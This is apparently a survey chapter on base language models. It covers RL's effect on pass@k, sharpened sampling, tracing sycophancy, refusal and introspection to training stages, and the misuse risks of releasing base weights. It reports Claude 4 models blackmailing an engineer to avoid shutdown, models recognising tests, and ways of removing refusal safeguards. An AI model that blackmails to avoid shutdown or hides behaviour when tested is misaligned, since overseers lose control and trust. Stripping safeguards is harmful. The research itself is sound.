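On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, this base model solved 23 at least once. A version that another group had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions more frequent and lost some rare ones. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy didn't close the gap. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised its pass@k at every *k* they tested, so post-training can add abilities if the data contains them.

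The mathematics results are the most relevant to base models, because the programming and image experiments started from models that were already tuned. Even the Qwen2.5 base models may not have been truly untuned.

### Lucky guesses and too much training

One objection is that a model given a thousand attempts can find the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model may also benefit more from luck than a tuned model because its guesses are more varied.

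Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was just guessing by reading its solutions to problems it rarely got right. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME. Guessing therefore can't explain all of the base model's successes, though these samples are small.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which counts a correct answer only if another model judges the reasoning correct too. It reports that the Qwen2.5-32B base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, and concludes that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. This measure is better in principle, but it relies on an 8-billion-parameter judge that can make mistakes.

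A different objection is that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly trains on problems where pass@256 has little room to improve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably high enough that pass@256 is already near 100%. More training on that problem can make success more reliable, but it also concentrates the model on the methods it already uses most, which may make it lose rare solutions to other problems.

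In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same problems twenty times. Between the fifth and twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the model was updated only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even in ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model could, so average pass@256 can fall while a model gains new abilities.

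Some of these gains may be luck, since a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Still, the experiment with failed problems shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to lower pass@256, and that the fall depends on how developers train the model.

### The dispute in 2026

Research from 2026 suggests that both sides are right about different tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) mostly found, as Yue and colleagues had, that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen3-14B base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The researchers note that this fits earlier reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can help a model solve a wider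 range of problems, mainly where the base model did badly.

Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that a model's pass@*k* can rise at large *k* without the model learning any new strategy. Suppose a base model uses the right method once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 100. Pass@1024 would rise from 10% to nearly 100%. They sorted solutions by method and found that the trained model used fewer methods per question (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24 for the base model). Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that didn't appear in the base model's sixteen attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model never uses that method.

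*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the most sceptical recent study, compares 20 released RL-trained models with the models they started from. Yang divides each gain into finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics tests. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as such after Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

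Yang's sample includes ProRL v2, from a project known for unusually long training. When it was tested on physics at the token limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing within that limit. However, all twenty models in the sample started from models that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger teacher, which may have left reinforcement learning less to add.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where the starting model had more to learn. *KARL* (2026) trained agents from the model GLM 4.5 Air and found that they scored higher with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. Sixteen is few for this dispute, because in Yue and colleagues' experiments the original model often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. But each attempt at a long agent task takes a lot of compute, so a success that requires hundreds of attempts may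 have little practical value.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers the most useful explanation of the conflicting results. In its experiments, which used synthetic problems and controlled pretraining data, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. Two studies of how models use familiar skills fit this account. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained to combine given numbers into a target number went on to solve problems with more numbers and with structures they hadn't seen. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning strengthened individual mathematical skills but left accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

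On standard mathematics tests, training seems to help mostly by raising the frequency of solutions that the starting model already produces. On tasks that the starting model can barely do, training sometimes extends what it can solve. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the balance between these two effects may be different for the largest ones.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

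If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more frequent, a better sampling method might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes sampling whole answers in proportion to P(answer)^α, where P is the base model's probability and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. In an example adapted from the paper, one possible answer begins with A and has a probability of 40%, while three begin with B and have probabilities of 20% each. Ordinary sampling begins with B 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 69%, because it squares the first-token probabilities of 40% and 60% and rescales them to sum to 1. Squaring the probability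 of each whole answer instead gives 0.16 to A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 to B, so A becomes the more likely start. The method can therefore avoid a likely first step that leads only to improbable solutions.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeated rewriting:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it.
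3. The program compares the old text *x* with the new text *x′* and accepts the new one with probability min{1, [P(x′)^α · Q(x | x′)] / [P(x)^α · Q(x′ | x)]}. Here Q is the probability that the rewriting step would turn one text into the other.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The program never checks whether an answer is correct. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

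| Method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sharpened sampling performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning and, on MATH500, kept the base model's pass@k at large *k*. But lowering the temperature alone achieved about three-quarters of sharpened sampling's gain in mathematics. The method's largest reported advantage over reinforcement learning, almost 60 points on HumanEval, was on a model that was already tuned and whose score had fallen during reinforcement learning.

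It also generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to sample from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

The results are weaker on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that sharpened sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 by only 2 to 4 points over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement, and more answers ended in repetition or without a final result. One likely reason is that sharpening favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. If a mistake is more likely than the correct solution, a larger α makes the mistake more common. Reinforcement learning can correct this because it rewards correct answers.

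### Labels that fit together

Another method tries to find out what a base model can recognize when no person can supply reliable answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. They search for true-or-false labels that the base model finds easy to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

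U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

where *xᵢ* is a claim, *yᵢ* is its label, α is a weight and *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true. Without *I*, the search could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

The search begins with eight random labels. At each step, the program picks a claim, gives it the label that the base model finds most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, so that the search can recover from early mistakes. It accepts lower scores less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the base model on the labels it produced.

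The tests mainly used Llama 3.1 base models. The "reference labels" column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on the benchmark's correct answers or, for the helpfulness task, on labels from individual people.

| Task | Model's own labels (%) | Reference labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 |
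| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 |

People scored only about 60% on the blog task, so the method brought out an ability that human labellers couldn't have taught. Wen and colleagues also applied the method to the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to train a reward model, and then an assistant, without human preference labels. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming.

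The method works only for concepts that already stand out to the model, which seriously limits its use in safety work. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. The labels might also be consistent with each other because they match what most people believe rather than what is true, and this would be hard to detect on questions that humans can't answer. Finally, the tasks involve judging an answer, which can be easier than producing one, so a model that recognizes a working cyberattack may still be unable to write it.

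### Using base models in safety evaluations

A base model's failure at a task doesn't show that the capability is absent. If the model fails 256 independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. That bound applies only to the prompt and sampling method used, and an unsuitable template can reduce a model's mathematics score to zero. Before treating a failure as reassuring, the evaluator should try worked examples, several formats, a lower temperature and some fine-tuning on related tasks.

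Success doesn't show that a model can use a capability reliably. Suppose an attack needs fifty steps to all succeed, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the attack about 8% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 99.5%, the model will complete the attack 78% of the time without learning any new steps. Better reliability alone can make a model dangerous, so the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities matters less for safety than it might seem.

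A rare success is also more worrying when the user can recognize it. An attacker who can test a thousand programs on a private copy of the target needs only one to work, so pass@1024 is a relevant measure. If every failed attempt alerts the defender, pass@1 is a better measure of the risk.

Testing a base checkpoint is most useful as an early warning before post-training. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang found that reinforcement learning improved performance on a problem only after the model had produced a correct solution. So a base model that occasionally succeeds at a dangerous task gives later training something to reinforce. Even if it succeeds on only 0.2% of attempts, about 3% of groups of sixteen attempts would contain a success. A developer who finds these occasional successes can prepare safeguards and plan closer testing before training begins.

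The base model can also help when an assistant fails a test and the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant lacks the ability or isn't using it. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 base models prompted with a simple template averaged below 2 out of 5 for safety, while their tuned versions scored 5. If a base model completes a task that the assistant tuned from it refuses, the ability was present before tuning, and a jailbreak or further fine-tuning might bring it back.

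Only tests of the tuned model can support a decision to release it. The base model is an especially poor substitute for long agent tasks, where success depends on using tools, recovering from errors and finishing within a budget. It is also becoming a poorer guide to the tuned model's abilities, because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much more of a model's ability than they did in 2022. Developers should repeat dangerous-capability tests after each major stage of that training, with the tools the released model will have, and should also test a version trained not to refuse.

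## Can a base model show where a behaviour came from?

Base models can also help explain a tuned model's behaviour. Suppose an assistant flatters its users. If the base model already writes flattering replies for an assistant in the same situations, post-training did not create the flattery, and a developer who wants to remove it may have to change the pretraining data. If the base model doesn't, post-training is the likely source.

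Either conclusion could be wrong. A base model may fail to flatter anyone only because the prompt confused it. Even if both models flatter users equally often, post-training may have replaced one pattern of flattery with another, in which case the tuned model inherited very little.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models invent references. It uses checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 because closed models come without a base version to compare.

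### Making the comparison fair

The two models need the same prompt format and sampling settings. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested tuned models in their chat format, then retested them with the base models' plain-text prompt and used the retest scores for the comparison. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) used the same sampling settings for the base and tuned models and switched off the tuned models' optional thinking mode, which would have given them extra computation.

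Two models given the same test may not both understand the task. *No Second Run* (2026) warns that a single test procedure can underestimate a base model, and takes the best score from several procedures at each checkpoint. Taking the best score makes sense for an ability but less sense for a habit such as flattery, because some prompt will make almost any base model flatter someone. For a habit, a researcher should instead report the rate for several ordinary prompts.

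Confidence matters too, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. On multiple-choice questions, they measure how far a model's own answer *a* leads an answer *x* that the user suggests:

gap = log P(a) − log P(x)

The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this gap. The model can switch to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% probability and the suggested one 20%, a gap of 1.1, while the tuned model gives them 98% and 0.5%, a gap of 5.3. The same push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's. Someone who only counted changed answers would wrongly conclude that post-training had made the model less easily influenced.

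Even in a fair comparison, a base model's answer shows more about what text it predicts than about what it prefers, because it writes as whichever character the prompt describes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term *alignment prior* for the range of good and bad behaviour a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular character. A base model can therefore have one alignment prior for "an AI assistant" and another for a named robot in a story.

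### Refusal without safety training

In 2024, interpretability researchers tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse harmful requests only in post-training. They gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted replies that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

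They then looked for a shared mechanism. Subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones gives a *refusal direction*. When the researchers added this direction to the base models' activity, the models refused over 88% of harmful requests and many harmless ones. To remove it, they subtracted from each activation *c* the part that lies along the direction *r* (scaled to length 1):

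c′ = c − (c · r) r

In Qwen and Gemma, this almost eliminated refusals. Directions taken from the chat models also worked in the base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) later used this result as the starting point for its own comparison of base and tuned models. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had.

Readers objected that the models weren't really untuned. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the next generation, describes pretraining on instruction data and on text from earlier Qwen models, and Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and many were statements that it didn't understand. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals, so chat training may have changed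 more in this model.

A later check used Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, though much of its output was nonsense. It refused all of them when the prompt began with an introduction describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The 13% suggests that ordinary web text is enough to produce some refusals, perhaps because people so often write that they can't help with something. But the introduction raised the rate to 100% without mentioning refusal, so a rate measured with a single prompt means little.

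Some developers now deliberately teach refusal in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, and included them in the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested its own base models to confirm that they had learned safe behaviour in pretraining. Attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time on the ordinary base model, and 2.9% and 1.0% of the time on the two versions with added safety reflections.

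### Changing what a model reads about AI

Comparing existing models can't show which part of the pretraining data caused a behaviour. To find out whether text about AI makes models behave badly, Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in what it said about AI. They trained the first on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents from the same collection. They trained the other two on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems faced difficult situations and behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

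The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers told the base model in the prompt that it was an AI assistant, and averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt with different wording and answer orders. They wrote synthetic documents for only some of the questions, so the results on the others show whether the effect spread. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

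| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra examples of bad AI behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Extra examples of good AI behaviour | 9 | 6 |

This is strong evidence that writing about AI affects how a base model expects an AI assistant to act. Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion. But the good examples described scenarios much like those in the test and explained why the AI rejected the bad option. The test also required only a choice between two answers. The effect on a long agent task could be much smaller.

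All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a system prompt asked them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The difference between them had shrunk from 36 points to 25. More targeted training might have reduced it further, because the safety data in post-training mostly covered misuse and toxic content rather than deception or power-seeking, and there was no reinforcement learning.

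The model with extra bad examples had the worst score before post-training but did better than the ordinary model afterwards, so the ranking of the base models did not predict the ranking of the assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

### Starting an experiment from a base checkpoint

An assistant is an awkward starting point for studying how training changes behaviour, because its developer has already trained it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. If researchers fine-tune it on bad advice, they can't easily tell how much that earlier training affected the result. If they start from a base model instead, they control all the post-training.

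O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super 120B Base, which had no earlier post-training, although NVIDIA puts assistant-style text into the pretraining data of related models. They wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed training data without becoming generally harmful. The experiment had four steps:

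1. They trained the base model on 600 million tokens. Half came from documents about a newly invented token, which explained that AI systems may misbehave when the token is present but behave normally otherwise. The other half repeated earlier pretraining data.
2. They taught the model the chat format with 200,000 ordinary conversations.
3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt.
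4. They tested it without the token.

The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The content of the documents explains only part of the reduction. Documents about harmless behaviour, such as an AI that relates every question to baking, lowered broad misalignment by about 13 points on average, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour.

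Having the model from every training stage also helped O'Brien and colleagues find where a weakness came from. A system prompt that mentioned "quarantine mode", without the token itself, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. The same prompt had produced no risky advice before the risky-advice training, so the wording became a trigger only during that stage.

The technique is not yet very convincing as a safety method. It failed on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. A simpler method, in which the training prompt includes an instruction to give harmful advice, did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

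Anthropic used the same kind of experiment to investigate why Claude 4 models, in a fictional scenario, would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations: the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had generalized badly, or safety training hadn't covered such situations, so Claude acted the way pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act.

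They favour the last explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing its trained character. Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on general chat data. With a large enough set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and alignment kept improving even in a model that hadn't been trained on them.

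This makes the pretraining explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because a treatment can work without reversing the original cause. The reinforcement learning also used only tasks that target harmlessness, which Kutasov and colleagues expected to reduce misalignment anyway. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether Claude 4's training on coding and other skills contributed to the blackmail. Repeating it with those tasks would be a better test.

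### Introspection appears after preference training

Researchers have also found behaviour that base models don't show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether a model can notice interference with its own internal activity. The experimenters add a direction representing a concept, such as bread, to this activity and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. The trials with injections alone would have made it seem fairly good at the task, but it was only predicting that a character in such a conversation would often say yes. The tuned version detected injected thoughts at a moderate rate and almost never reported one that wasn't there.

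The checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B show that this changed with DPO. The model still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO, false reports fell to almost zero and it detected some real injections. The experimenters then retrained from the supervised checkpoint in several ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-report rate, so a model that can't distinguish the trials scores about 0.

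| Training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |

DPO applied directly to the base model also worked, with a difference of 8.4 points. So the ability seems to depend on learning from the contrast between good and bad answers, rather than seeing good answers alone.

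Post-training can also hide this ability. Removing the refusal direction from the tuned Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose only to 7.3%. In the original experiments on Claude, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some older production models were reluctant to take part, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. An assistant that denies noticing anything may do so because it learned in post-training to deny having thoughts.

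### Recognizing a test

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used two sizes of Olmo 3 to investigate where models' ability to recognize tests comes from. They used sixteen pairs of prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the direction could separate real users' messages from benchmark questions.

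It could do so to some extent in the base models, and more accurately after supervised fine-tuning. The directions from the supervised, DPO and final models were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was less similar to them (0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger). For the 32-billion-parameter model, 0.9% of the base model's responses showed any sign of test awareness, rising to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning model.

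The internal result does not establish that the model recognises tests, because benchmark questions and chat messages differ in style, and a model can separate them without any idea that someone is testing it. The internal signal also barely predicted which responses would mention a test. Later training stages may matter more for behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models in OpenAI's o3 line reasoned more often about how a task might be a test as reinforcement learning progressed.

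### Why studies disagree about sycophancy

Researchers have blamed sycophancy on pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Yao and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from using one name for two behaviours. All the base models they tested already tended to follow a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The models even gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. But much of this was simple repetition, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much effect as the professor's opinion.

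The tendency to give up an answer after the user objects came mostly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most of the base models that could be measured kept at least 80% of their correct answers, even those given with low confidence. The tuned models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers. The results exclude one base model, OLMo 2, because it stopped replying with a letter.

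*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The table averages the scores over the three models. On the opinion test, 50% would mean the model agreed and disagreed with users equally often.

| Test | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
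| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, which is good evidence against it being the main direct cause in these models. But stronger assistants that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the supervised data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences could have entered that way.

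Yang and colleagues challenged the models differently from Yao and colleagues, which may explain why the high base score in the first row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' result. Yang and colleagues' simulated user gave reasons and citations for a wrong answer, while Yao and colleagues' user only expressed doubt. A base model may continue a persuasive argument even if it has no tendency to please people. Some base models gave malformed answers, so Yang and colleagues excluded incoherent ones from the last row.

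### What intermediate checkpoints add

Comparing only the first and last models can miss changes that cancel out. SmolLM3's base model abandoned correct answers 66% of the time. That rate fell to 25% after mid-training, rose to 53% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 43% in the final model. The first and last figures alone would suggest a steady improvement.

Intermediate checkpoints can also show that a "base" behaviour came from assistant data. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied 741 checkpoints from 30 training runs. They wrote a moral verdict into the assistant's first reply, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict than it did after a neutral remark. For Olmo 3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered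 the mix. For Apertus 8B, the rise came with supervised fine-tuning.

Huang and Cai also compared which questions made each model give in. Most base models already gave in to users, but their behaviour under pressure predicted little about which questions would affect the final assistant. The DPO checkpoint from the same training run predicted most of this pattern, and an assistant trained from the same base model by a different route predicted it much less well. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, 90% of the questions picked out by its own DPO checkpoint were among those where the final model was most vulnerable, compared with 50% of those picked out by the other assistant. Two models can therefore be equally sycophantic without one inheriting its particular weaknesses from the other.

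Yet some internal structure lasts from very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Olmo 3 7B's activity that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and asked what Alex would do. They found usable directions after 0.22% of pretraining, and adding these to the final assistant's activity still brought out the traits. This result fits the persona selection model, but it shows only that the assistant can still express a trait. Huang and Cai's results suggest that post-training largely determines when it does.

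Comparing checkpoints can show where in training a behaviour changed without showing why, because the data, the training method and the length of training often change together. To find the cause, researchers have to rerun the stage with one thing altered. The introspection experiments did this with only 5,000 preference pairs per run. Testing a cause in pretraining takes far more computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. But they also found that adding their synthetic documents in the last 1% of base-model training had a large effect, so researchers may be able to answer some questions about pretraining data without training a new model from scratch.

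## What are the risks of working with a base model?

Base models lack the training that makes an assistant polite and predictable. This creates risks when researchers sample from them, train on their output or write alongside them. A base model may help someone do harm, and researchers using one can easily draw wrong conclusions. A more speculative worry is that one of the characters it imitates might be a dangerous AI.

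### Harmful text and harmful requests

A base model can repeat insults and myths from its training text, and sometimes whole passages it has memorized, which may contain personal details. Perez and colleagues found that about 3.7% of their Gopher chatbot's replies were offensive. At that rate, a dataset of 100,000 replies would contain about 3,700 offensive ones.

Base models also answer harmful requests, although many people assumed that their poor instruction following would make them hard to misuse. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that base models carried out malicious instructions when given suitable examples in the prompt. Their outputs could be as risky as those of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes.

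For a developer deciding whether to publish a base model, the important question is how much it would add to what people can already do with an open assistant. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) sent 20 harmful requests to each of 14 small open models. The table shows how often some of these models complied.

| Model | Assistant (%) | Base (%) | Versions with safeguards removed (%) |
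|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30 | 88 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 75 | 82, 93 and 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | – | 100 |

The base models complied more often than their assistants. Only one base model could be compared with modified models from the same family, and it complied less often than they did. Its real compliance rate may be even lower, because Messenger's program looked for refusal phrases near the start of each reply and could count nonsense as compliance. The test also measured only whether a model complied with a request, not whether its answer was useful.

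Assistants with weakened safeguards are easy to find. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, identified 8,608 online repositories of open models whose descriptions suggested weakened safeguards. A sample of 20 modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. Sokhansanj also cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo these protections.

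If an equally capable open assistant exists, publishing its base version probably adds little for someone determined to misuse the model. Withholding the base version doesn't achieve much either. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b only as an assistant, and less than two weeks later a researcher published a version that behaved much more like a base model (VentureBeat, *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*).

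Releasing a base model could add more risk when the model is among the largest. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. A base model would save such a group the fine-tuning, but the group would still need the resources to run it. The added risk would be greater still if the developer had never published any weights, because the release would provide access to the model's capabilities as well as a version without safeguards.

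OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how a developer might estimate the added risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already did about as well on most of the biology tests. Gpt-oss is an assistant, but a developer could test a base model in the same way, by making a serious attempt to bring out its harmful abilities and then comparing it with existing open models. The 2025 results don't carry over to newer and stronger models.

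Missing knowledge can be a useful safeguard in base models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological hazards from a model's pretraining data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that this made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities through fine-tuning as post-training methods do. A base model trained on filtered data may therefore be safer to publish, at least in biology, than an assistant trained on unfiltered data.

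*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering can keep a model ignorant of a whole scientific field but doesn't durably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It also cites a finding that the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning is reasonable because the models have been getting stronger and developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

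### How base models mislead researchers

Much of a base model's output is unusable, and researchers can mistake a bad answer for a finding. A model that doesn't follow an instruction may lack the ability to carry it out, or it may be continuing the prompt as a different kind of document. Pythia's refusal rate changed so much with the wording around the request that testing only one version would have given a badly wrong estimate of how often it refuses.

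Even researchers who write about base models sometimes avoid using them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses how to use a powerful text predictor safely, but most of its examples come from tuned models. The researchers tried the base model davinci at a temperature of zero and got a lot of repetition and memorized text. They acknowledge that relying on tuned models makes their examples weaker evidence about pure predictors than they first appear.

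The variety of a base model's output also makes it easy to find a striking sample. If a model writes something alarming once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher who draws 500 samples has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. Readers who see only a screenshot of that sample can't tell how rare it was.

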